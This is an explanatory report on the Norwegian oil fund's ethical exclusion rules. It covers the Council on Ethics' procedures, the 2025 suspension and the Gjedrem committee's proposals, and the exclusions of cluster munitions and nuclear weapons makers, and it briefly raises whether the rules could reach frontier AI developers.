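# Weapons exclusions and the Norwegian oil fund's "unacceptable risk" standard, and whether it could apply to frontier AI developers

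## Norway's oil fund and how it decides which companies to avoid

Exclusion is an investor's refusal, on ethical grounds, to own a company's shares or bonds. Many pension funds and banks exclude the makers of cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which holds the state's savings from oil and gas, does the same, and it has also excluded companies because of an "unacceptable risk" that they contribute to serious wrongdoing, now or in the future. That second rule does not depend on what a company makes, so in principle it could apply to a business whose products are on no list of forbidden products, including a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). Whether it would apply in practice depends a good deal on who applies the rule and how, which Norway is now revising.

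The fund invests only outside Norway. The Ministry of Finance is responsible for it, and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it. It was worth 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025, up 1,526 billion from a year earlier, according to the bank's annual report, *Årsrapport og regnskap 2025*. By October 2026 it had passed 22,000 billion kroner (about 2.3 trillion US dollars), according to Tollersrud's analysis for the broadcaster NRK, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (2026), which makes it the largest fund of its kind in the world. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), puts its holdings at more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries. The fund also pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline, *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules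 after US scrutiny*.

The fund chooses few of its companies individually. The ministry sets a benchmark of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds, built on broad global indices, and lets Norges Bank depart from it only within a narrow limit, as the Norwegian government explained in its mandate for the latest review of the rules. The fund therefore owns most large listed companies by default, and its ethical rules work by removing companies. When Norges Bank excludes a company, the company also leaves the benchmark, so the bank's managers are not measured against an index that still contains it. The state takes any resulting loss or gain. That sum is trivial for a small manufacturer but not for the largest American technology companies. Ten companies, most of them American technology companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, make up more than 20 percent of the fund's share portfolio.

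### Two duties

The ethical framework goes back to a government committee chaired by the law professor Hans Petter Graver. Its 2003 report, NOU 2003: 22, gave the fund two duties. The fund should earn good returns, so that present and future generations benefit from the oil wealth, and it should avoid contributing to gross wrongdoing.

The second duty needs justification because a small shareholder does not run the company and may know very little about what happens in its factories. The Graver committee argued that owning shares can itself be a form of contribution. An investor buys a share to profit from what the company does, and the fund does not have to buy into any particular company. If the profit comes from forced labour, the owner has chosen to take part of it. This duty concerns the fund's own part in the wrong, so it is much less vulnerable to the objection that selling only passes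 the share to another buyer while the company carries on as before. That objection would be strong if the aim were to make the company stop.

In November 2004 the state set up the Council on Ethics by royal decree, as an independent body that assesses companies against the ethical criteria. In 2021 the Storting, Norway's parliament, unanimously affirmed that the fund has two "equally important" ethical objectives, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). They are to generate returns for current and future generations, and to avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. The Storting did not say what should happen when the two objectives conflict sharply.

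### Product criteria and conduct criteria

The guidelines contain product criteria and conduct criteria. The product criteria, in section 3, exclude companies for what they make, regardless of their conduct, and cover certain types of weapons, tobacco, recreational cannabis, and coal. The conduct criteria, in section 4, allow exclusion for how a company acts or what it contributes to. The Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria* states that the human rights criterion applies where there is an "unacceptable risk that the company contributes to or is responsible for" serious or systematic violations. Other conduct criteria cover violations in war and conflict, arms sales to states that use the weapons unlawfully, severe environmental damage, greenhouse gas emissions, and corruption and other serious financial crime.

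The product criteria for weapons, tobacco and cannabis require exclusion, so applying them takes less judgement than applying the conduct criteria, which only permit it. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, product exclusions "follow almost automatically" from political directions. The remaining work is mostly research, such as finding every tobacco producer in a portfolio far larger than the ones commercial screening firms usually cover, or deciding which of the hundreds of components in a nuclear weapon count as key. The rule-makers made exclusion for conduct optional partly because they preferred that the fund first try to change companies, and partly because nobody could realistically assess every company the criteria might cover.

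The conduct criteria also concern the risk of present or future violations and are not meant to punish a company for its past. *Hvor ansvarlig er Oljefondet*, a short report from ForUM, a Norwegian network of civil society organisations, makes this point about the guidelines. A terrible record is evidence of the risk of future violations, but a company that has credibly changed may stay in the fund.

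Politicians have lengthened the list twice since 2015. In 2016 they added criteria for coal and climate. The coal rule at first covered mining companies and power producers that based more than 30 percent of their business on thermal coal. From 2019 it also covered companies with very large coal operations that made up a smaller share of their business. In 2021 politicians added arms sales, recreational cannabis and financial crime beyond corruption, and specified that the weapons rule covers systems for delivering nuclear weapons, such as submarines. The Council had raised the question of delivery systems after hiring a nuclear weapons expert in 2017, but thought the existing text gave it too little ground to act. Politicians have therefore added new kinds of product to the rules without the Council first stretching the old wording to cover them.

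### From a news report to an exclusion

A labour-rights case is a good example of the procedure that applied until November 2025, because the Council has described its work on such cases in some detail. Suppose a local organisation reports on migrant factory workers who paid large recruitment fees to get their jobs and whose residence permits depend on their employer. The factory belongs to a listed company in which the fund owns shares.

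The Council's information services find the story while scanning media articles and reports from non-governmental organisations in many languages. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases between 2015 and 2025 but was in contact with only about 60 companies a year, giving priority to those with the highest risk of involvement in serious violations. It would probably not pursue a single report of poor conditions, since these are common and the threshold for exclusion is high. It would give more attention to signs of coercion.

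If the Council takes the case up, it often sends consultants to inspect the factory, usually along with others in the same industry or country to compare the findings. It also contacts the company, which cannot avoid scrutiny by refusing to answer. The Council acknowledges that consultants cannot always go where conditions are worst, because it is unsafe, and that the political situation in some countries has recently stopped such investigations. It receives more information than it did ten years ago but is not sure that the information is any better.

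The company can present its side early on and later comment on the draft recommendation. The Council on Ethics met around 125 companies over the period, mostly at the companies' request. It learned not to put much weight on policy documents, which companies may not carry out, and began to ask for whistleblowing reports, action plans and signs that senior managers supported them. What a company said or provided could change the result. In its comments on an earlier review of the guidelines, the Council noted that the fund can avoid a breach if it sells its shares or if the company changes its behaviour, which can happen during the assessment.

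The Council recommends exclusion when the abuse is serious, systematic and likely to continue. If the case is less certain, it may recommend formal observation, which means it watches the company, normally for four years. It cannot recommend active ownership, the use of dialogue, votes and shareholder proposals to change a company from within. The recommendation goes to the board of Norges Bank, which makes the final decision and can choose any of these measures. After the bank announced a decision, the Council published its full reasoning, even when the bank had not followed its advice. Other investors used these documents, some of them based on years of investigation, as free research.

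The results over the eleven years from 2015 to 2025, from the same account by the Council, were as follows.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Norges Bank excluded the company on the Council's recommendation | 88 |
| Norges Bank placed the company under observation | 23 |
| Norges Bank chose active ownership after the Council had recommended exclusion or observation | 10 |
| Norges Bank revoked an earlier exclusion | 20 |
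| Norges Bank ended an observation | 12 |

Thirteen of the 88 exclusions resulted from changes in the guidelines rather than in the companies' conduct. The Council had recommended excluding seven of the 23 companies under observation. Including the ten cases of active ownership, the bank chose a milder measure than the Council advised at least 17 times, though its board usually agreed with the Council. Of the twelve observations that ended, two led to exclusion, and the other ten companies returned to normal standing because the risk had fallen.

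Coal accounts for the largest group of exclusions, with 65 companies at the end of 2025. Norges Bank made these decisions without the Council on Ethics, because it handles the coal criterion by itself. In October 2026, Reuters named fourteen companies that the fund excludes for their part in nuclear weapons, including Boeing, Airbus and Lockheed Martin. On the conduct side, the Council calculates that nearly one in four of the period's decisions to exclude or observe concerned a company linked to conflict in Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the West Bank. Labour rights came up in nearly as large a share of its recommendations. Corruption cases take a lot of work and rarely end in exclusion. The Council found that the hardest part of these cases is assessing future risk.

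### The suspension of November 2025

In August 2025, weeks before a general election, the newspaper *Aftenposten* revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bomber aircraft used in Gaza. *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026), published by NRK, recounts what followed. The leader of the Socialist Left Party said she would not negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had left a number of companies. On 18 August, Norges Bank promised to work more closely with the Council and to share its new AI-based monitoring tools, according to European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny*. On 25 August, the fund announced its exit from five Israeli companies and from Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers the Israeli military had used in Gaza and the West Bank.

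The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the exclusion of Caterpillar. A Republican senator suggested tariffs on Norway, and others in his party wanted visa restrictions for the fund's managers. What the Council did next could cause the Norwegian government more trouble. A United Nations rapporteur had criticised Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft that July for their business in Israel, and the reasoning used to exclude Caterpillar, a bulldozer maker, might also apply to companies that sell cloud services. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* put the fund's holdings in the three companies at 103 billion dollars at the end of June 2025, a little over 5 percent of its total assets. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former prime minister and secretary-general of NATO, said that selling its shares in some of the world's largest companies would go against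 the purpose of a broad global index fund.

Alphabet is a frontier AI developer through its subsidiary Google, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the computing capacity that other developers depend on. The government stopped the procedure before it could reach these companies, whose shares a judgement about AI would also put in question.

On 4 November the Storting asked for a review and a pause. Labour needed the votes of the right-wing opposition because most of its usual allies were against the move, according to *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*, a Bulgarian report from Investor.bg that draws on Bloomberg. The Socialist Left politician Ingrid Fiskaa had no doubt that fear of President Trump's reaction was behind the vote. Other opposition politicians pointed out that more than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, where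 the authorities might seize them, as Gwladys Fouche reported for Reuters. The government firmly denied that this was the motive. Its official reasons were the most serious security situation since the Second World War, supply chains that run through many countries, and a blurred line between military and civilian technology. Both explanations could be true, because a fund with more than half its money in one country has a financial reason to worry about that country's government, whether or not ministers agree with its arguments.

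The interim guidelines took effect on 7 November 2025. They keep every criterion, but the Council may no longer advise exclusion or observation, and Norges Bank may no longer decide on either. The Council still monitors and investigates companies, and it intends to apply the same threshold as before. When it finds an unacceptable risk, it now sends the bank an unpublished risk assessment. The bank can talk to the company, vote at its shareholder meetings, or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate. A company sold this way stays in the benchmark, and the bank may deviate only slightly from the benchmark, so the bank would find it hard to sell all its shares in a company the size of Microsoft. The Council can still recommend that the bank readmit an excluded company, and it still publishes those recommendations.

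Reuters reported that the fund had made no ethical divestments under the interim rules by mid-October 2026. Cecilie Hellestveit, one of the Council's five members, resigned because she believed its work was being sidelined. *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, a report for Norway's trade union confederation LO, describes the change as the most extensive to the framework since 2004.

### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

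On the same day, 7 November, the government appointed a committee of nine under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank. It delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026. The committee proposes that the Council on Ethics stay independent and, as under the interim arrangement, assess whether a company poses an unacceptable risk without recommending what to do about it. Norges Bank would choose the measure and regain the power to exclude companies. Under the proposal, the bank should generally try active ownership first and exclude only companies that do not respond. It should also rehearse how it would act if a conflict escalated into war. The committee's most disputed proposal on weapons is an exception to the nuclear rule for companies from allied nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

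The committee also restates the two duties, and in NHH's summary the balance between them seems to have shifted slightly. The fund should "first" contribute to welfare for present and future generations and "at the same time" seek to avoid companies that pose an unacceptable risk. In 2021, the second objective was to ensure that the fund did not own such companies. "Seek to avoid" is a weaker commitment than "ensure", although a translated summary is limited evidence of a change.

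Press accounts differ on whether the Council's assessments would still be public. Tollersrud writes that the Council's advice to the bank would not be. Fouche, in *Le fonds souverain norvégien devrait investir dans les géants de la défense*, reports that the Council's reports would no longer be published automatically, which leaves room for publishing some of them. According to NHH, where the committee member Alexander Cappelen is a professor, the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them should remain public. Most likely, Norges Bank would give reasons for its exclusions while the Council's own analysis would normally stay private. If so, the public would lose the most information in cases where the bank decides against exclusion. Under the old rules, anyone could compare the Council's argument with the bank's decision and judge whether the bank had been too lenient,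 but under the new rules outsiders might never learn that the Council had found an unacceptable risk.

In late October, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who chairs the Council, called the plan a dramatic weakening of the fund's ethical compass and said he would stay until the government made its decision but resign if it adopted the proposals, ABC Color reported. He mainly argues that the open procedure kept politics out of the decisions, because an independent body applied published criteria and everyone could see how. Martin Sandbu of the *Financial Times* similarly argues that a weaker Council invites politicians at home and abroad to press harder.

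The committee shares this worry but reaches a different conclusion. It warned that other countries may increasingly see ethical exclusions as political acts and retaliate. *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the Norwegian government's annual white paper on the fund, had expressed a similar concern. On this view, a detailed public indictment of an American company by a body that the Norwegian state appoints is bound to look like foreign policy. The Caterpillar episode lends some support to this view. But Norges Bank is also a state institution, and it would still be excluding the company even if it gave a shorter explanation. The proposal would clearly reduce the pressure on the bank to act, because the bank would no longer have to respond to a public recommendation.

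The proposals are not yet law. They go out for public consultation, and the government will present its own version in a white paper in spring 2027. The Storting will probably vote in the middle of that year, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*. The interim guidelines apply until then.

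## Cluster munitions: excluding a company for what it makes

Cluster munitions are the clearest example of a product criterion in use. The fund sold its shares in the makers of these weapons in 2005, three years before governments agreed on a treaty to ban them. Enough time has passed to see what happened to the companies.

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or artillery shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called bomblets or submunitions, over a wide area. Some types carry sixteen bomblets and others more than six hundred. The bomblets cover so much ground that an army aiming at soldiers can hardly avoid hitting nearby civilians. Many also fail to explode when they land and remain in fields and villages for years, much like landmines.

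The Advisory Council on Ethics' *Recommendation on Exclusion of Cluster Weapons from the Government Petroleum Fund* (2005) illustrates the second fault with figures from the 1991 Gulf War. Twelve rockets could scatter 7,728 bomblets, and the Pentagon later estimated that about 16 percent had failed to explode. At that rate, twelve rockets would leave around 1,236 live bomblets across 12 to 24 square kilometres, or 50 to 100 per square kilometre. Manufacturers often gave failure rates of 2 to 5 percent, while mine clearers reported 10 to 30 percent. Even at 2 percent, twelve rockets would leave about 155 live bomblets, and farmers could not safely use the land until somebody had cleared it.

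The latest casualty figures come from the *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the annual report of a coalition of campaign groups. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), which says the real number is probably higher because many casualties go unreported. Civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* calls this the third-highest annual toll on record, after a peak of 1,172 in 2022, and reports that around two-fifths of the casualties were children. *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, puts the increase on the previous year at nearly 240 percent.

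Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) attributes 946 of the casualties to attacks and 117 to leftover bomblets. So in a year of heavy fighting, the wide-area effect caused most of the harm. The balance is different in Laos, the most heavily contaminated country, where bomblets from a war that ended half a century ago still hurt people.

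### The wording of the weapons rule

The weapons rule is a single sentence in section 3 of the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2014). It bars the fund from investing in a company that develops or produces weapons that "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use". The ban also covers key components of these weapons and work done by entities the company controls. The rule lists eight kinds of weapon: biological, chemical, nuclear and incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

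The most important phrase in the Norwegian test is "normal use." The test covers what happens when a weapon works as designed and an army uses it for its intended purpose. A rule based on what a weapon could do would exclude the whole arms industry, because soldiers can murder civilians with almost any weapon. A soldier who shoots a civilian has misused a rifle, so the rifle's maker stays in the fund. Cluster rockets leave live bomblets across the surrounding fields even when an army uses them normally, by firing them at a military target.

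Russia disputes this. According to Reuters, it has long argued that cluster munitions are lawful and that humanitarian problems come from using them improperly, which would put them in the same class as rifles. This argument partly answers the first fault, because an attack on vehicles in an empty desert may hurt no civilians at the time. It is much weaker against the second, because the number of duds depends on the fuse and the ground and hardly at all on the attacker's intentions. The 2004 version of the Norwegian rule left more room for cases in between, because it covered weapons that "may" violate humanitarian principles through normal use. The later English text omits "may". In practice, cluster munitions are excluded because they are on the list, so nobody has to show that every use of them breaks a principle.

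If a company sells ordinary weapons to a state that uses them unlawfully, the fund can exclude it under the conduct criteria, but this requires examining the buyer, the war and the dates of delivery. Under the product criterion, the Council only has to find out what the company makes.

The ministry added the word "develop" in 2021. A government committee had proposed the change in 2020, along with adding lethal autonomous weapons to the list, according to *Norway's Ethical Recommendations*, a page from Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. The ministry did not add autonomous weapons. "Develop" extends the rule to a company that is designing a listed weapon but has not yet built one. The Council had been moving that way for some time. In 2005, Norges Bank wrote to arms companies on the Council's behalf and asked whether they were "planning to produce" cluster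 munitions.

A "key component" is harder to define. The Advisory Council on Ethics counted the canister, the bomblets and other parts essential to the weapon's functioning. It included the canister because manufacturers usually design it specially for cluster munitions. It also counted fuses, and thought guidance mechanisms could count because they let an aircraft drop the bomb from a greater height. It declined to write a complete list because the weapons vary so much. Its reasoning suggests that a firm would not be excluded for selling ordinary steel or screws to a bomb factory, although the Council did not discuss such a firm.

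Finally, a parent company is held responsible for the entities it controls. The European aerospace group EADS (now Airbus) and the French company Thales each owned half of a joint venture, TDA, that made artillery shells with sixteen bomblets each. The Council recommended excluding both companies, although neither had a majority. The ministry then also excluded bonds from EADS Finance BV, so that the fund could not lend to the group through its financing arm.

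The weapons rule has no minimum share of revenue, unlike the coal rule, which sets a 30 percent threshold for mining companies' revenue from thermal coal. A large manufacturer meets the criterion for exclusion if it has one small factory making fuses for bomblets. This makes the weapons rule easy to apply but rather blunt, because the fund also gives up its investment in the company's aircraft, ships and electronics.

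### The first exclusions, and the norm behind them

On 16 June 2005, the Council sent its recommendation to the Ministry of Finance, which made the final decisions at the time. It named seven companies: General Dynamics, L-3 Communications, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin, Alliant Techsystems, EADS and Thales. The Council investigated mostly by reading company websites and a commercial weapons database, and by consulting mine clearers, campaigners and Norway's defence research institute. General Dynamics, L-3 and EADS confirmed their work in letters to Norges Bank. The other four did not reply, and for them the Council relied on what they advertised or on the database.

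The ministry accepted the advice two weeks later and gave Norges Bank until the end of August to sell. The ministry announced the exclusions on 2 September, after the sales were complete. The holdings had been worth almost 2.2 billion kroner, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *A Further Eight Companies Excluded from the Petroleum Fund* (2005). The eight in the title includes EADS Finance as a separate company.

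No treaty banned cluster munitions in 2005, and the Advisory Council on Ethics acknowledged that international law placed no specific restrictions on them. A few years earlier, this would have prevented the fund from excluding a company for making them. The fund's Advisory Commission on International Law was set up in 2001 to ensure that its investments did not conflict with Norway's treaty obligations. The commission could act against a maker of anti-personnel landmines because Norway had joined the treaty against them, but it had no such basis for acting against a maker of cluster bombs.

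The 2004 guidelines added an ethical basis for exclusion to the legal one. The Council relied on two principles from the laws of war: distinction, which requires an army to separate military from civilian targets, and proportionality, which requires it to weigh the likely human suffering against the military advantage. These principles apply to how armies fight rather than to any particular weapon. The Council argued that the ordinary use of cluster munitions may well violate them, especially the principle of distinction, and that an investor who objects to the result should therefore not own shares in the companies that make them.

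The Graver committee had already placed cluster weapons in the forbidden category, and Norway's elected parliament, the Storting, had agreed before the fund excluded any company. The Council still had to decide which products counted as cluster weapons, and it made one exception, for an American bomb with two versions, the CBU-97 and CBU-105. The bomb carries at most ten submunitions, each built to seek out armoured vehicles and explode only when it hits one. The Council thought this weapon posed little risk to civilians, either during an attack or afterwards, and that its makers should therefore stay in the fund.

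### Textron and the 2008 treaty

The exception lasted three years, until governments negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapon. It also requires member states to destroy their stockpiles within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten and help victims, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

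Article 2 of the treaty contains a technical definition. A cluster munition is a conventional weapon designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. A weapon escapes the ban only if it meets all of the following conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
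- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each can also deactivate itself electronically

The American company Textron made the bomb that the Council had exempted. Textron described it on its website as a weapon with 40 warheads that could search 30 acres for vehicles. When Norges Bank asked whether it was a cluster munition under the new definition, Textron replied in July 2008 that the bomb met several of the conditions for exemption but not those on number and weight. The Council on Ethics (2008) recommended excluding the company the next month. By the end of the year the fund had sold Textron shares worth almost 249 million kroner, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Cluster weapons manufacturer excluded from the Government Pension Fund* (2009). Textron became the ninth cluster munitions producer excluded from the fund.

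The bomb had not changed since 2005, and the Council presented no new evidence that it harmed civilians. The Council had only replaced its own definition with the treaty's. It had good reasons to do so, since many governments had negotiated the new definition, a company could check its products against it, and the Council no longer had to judge how often a particular fuse would fail. But the change also moved the exclusion slightly away from the idea of harm in normal use, because a weapon that the Council had considered acceptable on humanitarian grounds was now excluded for the number of its parts. Campaigners would answer that manufacturers have always promised reliable bomblets and that a strict line is safer than trusting them. That seems a reasonable precaution, given the gap between the manufacturers' failure rates and the mine clearers'.

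The Council on Ethics used the treaty only to define cluster munitions. It expected companies to make them from then on only in countries outside the treaty, where production would be legal, and said this had no bearing on its assessment. An American company could therefore be unacceptable to the fund even if it obeyed every law that applied to it.

### Is buying shares a form of assistance?

Whether the Convention on Cluster Munitions bans investment in producers depends on how Article 1(1)(c) is read. The article forbids a state to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, which includes producing cluster munitions, but it does not mention investment. If investing counts as assisting production, exclusion would be a legal duty in every member state.

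Those who read the treaty's ban on assistance broadly argue that investing in a manufacturer is assistance in the ordinary sense of the word, because shareholders and lenders provide the capital it needs and take a share of the profit. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said that investing in the production of cluster munitions may fall under the prohibition, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb. Those who read the ban narrowly point out that most investors buy their shares from other investors, so the manufacturer receives nothing from the sale. Even a new loan usually goes into the company's general funds, which also pay for its other products and overheads. The British government took a middle position in 2009, when it told Parliament that the treaty ruled out direct financing of cluster munitions but not indirect financing.

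Norway had already dealt with the same phrase in the landmine treaty. In 2002 the Advisory Commission on International Law concluded that the fund's shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering, which made anti-personnel mines, could be regarded as conflicting with the treaty's ban on assistance. That case was easier than one involving a private pension fund would be, because the treaty binds states and the shareholder was a state.

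Several countries have passed laws against financing cluster munitions, and these differ a good deal in how much they prohibit. Belgium acted first, in March 2007, before the cluster treaty existed. It banned the financing of companies that make the weapons, but exempted index funds and finance for projects clearly unrelated to the weapons. New Zealand's Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act of 2009 makes it an offence to provide or invest funds while intending or knowing that they will be used to develop or produce cluster munitions. The Dutch rules, in force since January 2013, bar financial firms from supporting companies that produce, sell or distribute the weapons, with an exemption for index investments in which such companies make up less than 5 percent.

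New Zealand's test is hard for a prosecutor to meet, because someone who buys shares in a conglomerate can rarely know what the money will pay for. The Belgian and Dutch laws avoid this problem by covering investment in the company, whatever the money pays for, but their exemptions for index investments leave a large gap. A manufacturer such as Textron is a tiny part of any broad index, and a fund built like Norway's owns it only because the index contains it. The Norwegian guidelines deal with this more thoroughly, because an excluded company is also removed from the fund's benchmark. But they bind only one investor, while a national law covers every bank and pension fund in the country.

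### Whose list?

Investors usually speak of "controversial weapons", a term with no agreed meaning. The European Union's disclosure rules for investors apply it to anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. A separate treaty bans each. The Norwegian list contains these four and four more, including nuclear weapons. Lists disagree mainly over nuclear weapons, which several of Norway's allies regard as essential to their defence.

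KLP, a large Norwegian pension company, uses a weapons criterion that corresponds to the fund's and relies on the Council's understanding of a key component. The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand excludes weapons makers more broadly. Its *Q4 2025 exclusion list* includes Thales, Raytheon and Rolls-Royce, none of which appeared in December 2024 on the fund's own list, Norges Bank's *Observation and exclusion of companies*. Norwegian investors that exclude weapons makers on ethical grounds can therefore differ on whether a particular arms company is "controversial".

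They agree about cluster munitions, however. Textron and the South Korean company Poongsan were on Storebrand's list at the end of 2025, and a year earlier they were the only two companies that Norges Bank still listed for cluster munitions. In 2006, the Council recommended excluding Poongsan and compared the effect of unexploded bomblets to that of anti-personnel mines. Norges Bank may since have reclassified one of the two companies. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the Council recommended that year changing the grounds for one company's exclusion from cluster munitions to nuclear weapons.

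### How a company gets back in

The fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering for fourteen years. In November 2015 the company published a statement that it did not design, produce or sell anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions or their key components. The Council on Ethics asked whether this applied to the whole group, and the company confirmed by email on 1 December that it did. Three weeks later the Council advised Norges Bank to lift the exclusion (*Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Singapore Technologies Engineering Ltd*, 2015). The bank announced its decision to do so on 30 September 2016. KLP, which had excluded the company since December 2001, readmitted it for the same reason and cited the bank's decision.

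The recommendation is about two pages long. A company that has stopped making the product no longer meets a product criterion, so the Council does not need to ask whether managers regret what they did or might do it again. That is a great advantage over the labour cases, in which the Council has to judge whether improvements will last. However, the only published evidence is a statement on the company's website and an email. A false statement would be risky for a listed company with many defence customers, but the Council describes no independent check.

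The recommendation does not discuss why the company stopped, so it is unclear whether the exclusion was the cause. The company's statement came thirteen years after the exclusion, which is compatible with pressure from investors but does little to prove it. In the statement the company calls itself "a responsible military technology manufacturer", which suggests that it cared about its reputation, but that could be its reputation with governments and other customers as well as with investors.

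The seven companies from 2005 are a better test because their later history is documented in the Council on Ethics' *Cluster munitions*, which lists its recommendations by year, and in announcements by the ministry and the bank.

| Company | Cluster munitions work in 2005 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | Fuses for bomblets | Readmitted in 2019, excluded again in 2024 over nuclear weapons |
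| L-3 Communications | Safety and arming devices | Readmitted after a 2010 recommendation; its successor L3Harris excluded in 2024 over nuclear weapons |
| Raytheon | Air-launched weapons carrying bomblets | Readmitted in January 2017 |
| Lockheed Martin | Rockets with 644 bomblets each | Ended this work by 2013 but remained excluded over nuclear weapons |
| Alliant Techsystems | Bombs with 202 bomblets each | Ended this work by 2013 but remained excluded over nuclear weapons |
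| EADS (now Airbus) | Half of a joint venture making shells | Ended this work by April 2006 but remained excluded over nuclear weapons |
| Thales | Half of the same joint venture | Readmitted after a 2009 recommendation |

All seven companies stopped making cluster munitions, but it is hard to tell how much investors contributed by selling their shares, because the treaty closed the market in every country that joined during the same period. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance accepted that EADS, and later Lockheed Martin and Alliant Techsystems, no longer made cluster munitions, but it kept all three out of the fund because of their nuclear work. The hope of readmission is therefore very unlikely to have persuaded those three to stop.

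The sums were also small. In 2005 the fund sold less than 2.2 billion kroner of shares and bonds across the whole group, which is unlikely to have changed the cost of capital for companies of this size. Its holdings have grown since then. In June 2024, shortly before the second exclusion, it held 8.32 billion kroner of General Dynamics shares, according to the pensions magazine IPE. Investors could more plausibly claim to have helped more slowly, by treating cluster munitions as disreputable before the treaty existed and by giving companies a reason to declare publicly that they had left the business, though this effect is difficult to measure.

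A company can also leave the business while its country does not. The fund readmitted the South Korean group Hanwha in 2021, fourteen years after excluding it, because it no longer produced cluster munitions, according to the Council on Ethics' *Hanwha Corp revocation of exclusion* (2021). Yet South Korea is among the nine countries where the latest *Monitor* found evidence of new production. This hardly matters for the Graver committee's purpose, since the fund no longer profits from Hanwha's bomblets, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants fewer bomblets in the world.

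### A norm under strain

Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention took effect in March 2025. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that no state had previously left a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Reuters counts 112 remaining member states and names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users of the weapon, all outside the treaty. Nine countries have new production, including China, Israel, North Korea and Russia, and The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the Israeli production is for an American contract. Human Rights Watch says the United States and Turkey plan to transfer more cluster munitions to other countries.

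None of this changes the fund's rule directly. The Council borrowed the treaty's definition, which stays the same when states leave, and it decided in 2008 that a producer's home country need not be a member. North Korea's arsenal has no shareholders, so selling shares has no effect on it. The danger to the rule is political. Norway could exclude American cluster bomb makers fairly comfortably while most of its European allies had renounced the weapon and Western companies were leaving the business. It would be more awkward to exclude a company that supplied cluster shells to an ally preparing to defend itself against Russia, and the argument would soon resemble the one over nuclear weapons.

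In any case, the fund could not currently exclude such a company, because the interim guidelines allow no new exclusions. They repeat the "normal use" test and the list of eight weapons almost word for word, but use them only to identify companies "for potential ownership activities". Textron and Poongsan remain excluded only because the authorities excluded them before November 2025.

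## Nuclear weapons: a product rule that allies' deterrence calls into question

The Norwegian guidelines list nuclear weapons in the same sentence as cluster munitions, and the fund treats the makers of both the same way. Nuclear weapons have been on the list since the government's revised budget for 2004, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Government Pension Fund*. Norway has renounced cluster munitions, but it belongs to NATO, which relies on American, British and French nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The fund therefore refuses to invest in companies that help build weapons Norway's own defence relies on.

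### What counts as producing a nuclear weapon

Governments divide the work on a nuclear weapon among many contractors, so which of them the fund excludes depends largely on what counts as a key component. KLP's *Decision to exclude companies* quotes the Council on Ethics' reasoning from 2015 that every component must fulfil some necessary function, or it would not be part of the weapon. If so, a test of necessity cannot separate the key components from the rest. The exclusions suggest that the Council mostly looks for work that is specific to nuclear weapons.

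In January 2006, for example, the fund announced that it had excluded Honeywell, an American industrial group, because of work connected with nuclear weapons testing. That work later seems to have ended, according to a submission to the Gjedrem committee by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2026). But Honeywell also took part in a joint venture, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, which produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes a warhead's explosion more powerful. About half of it decays every twelve years, so an arsenal needs fresh supplies. The Council considered tritium a key component and in 2018 advised keeping Honeywell out of the fund.

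Honeywell had given assurances that it did not produce nuclear missiles or warheads, according to Shephard Media's *Norway's wealth fund excludes nine groups from portfolio*. Even if that was true, the fund could still exclude it, because supplying a gas that goes into the warhead is enough under the rule. The fund excluded two other partners in the venture, Fluor and Huntington Ingalls, at the same time. As with Airbus and Thales's joint venture in cluster shells, the fund did not require majority ownership for exclusion.

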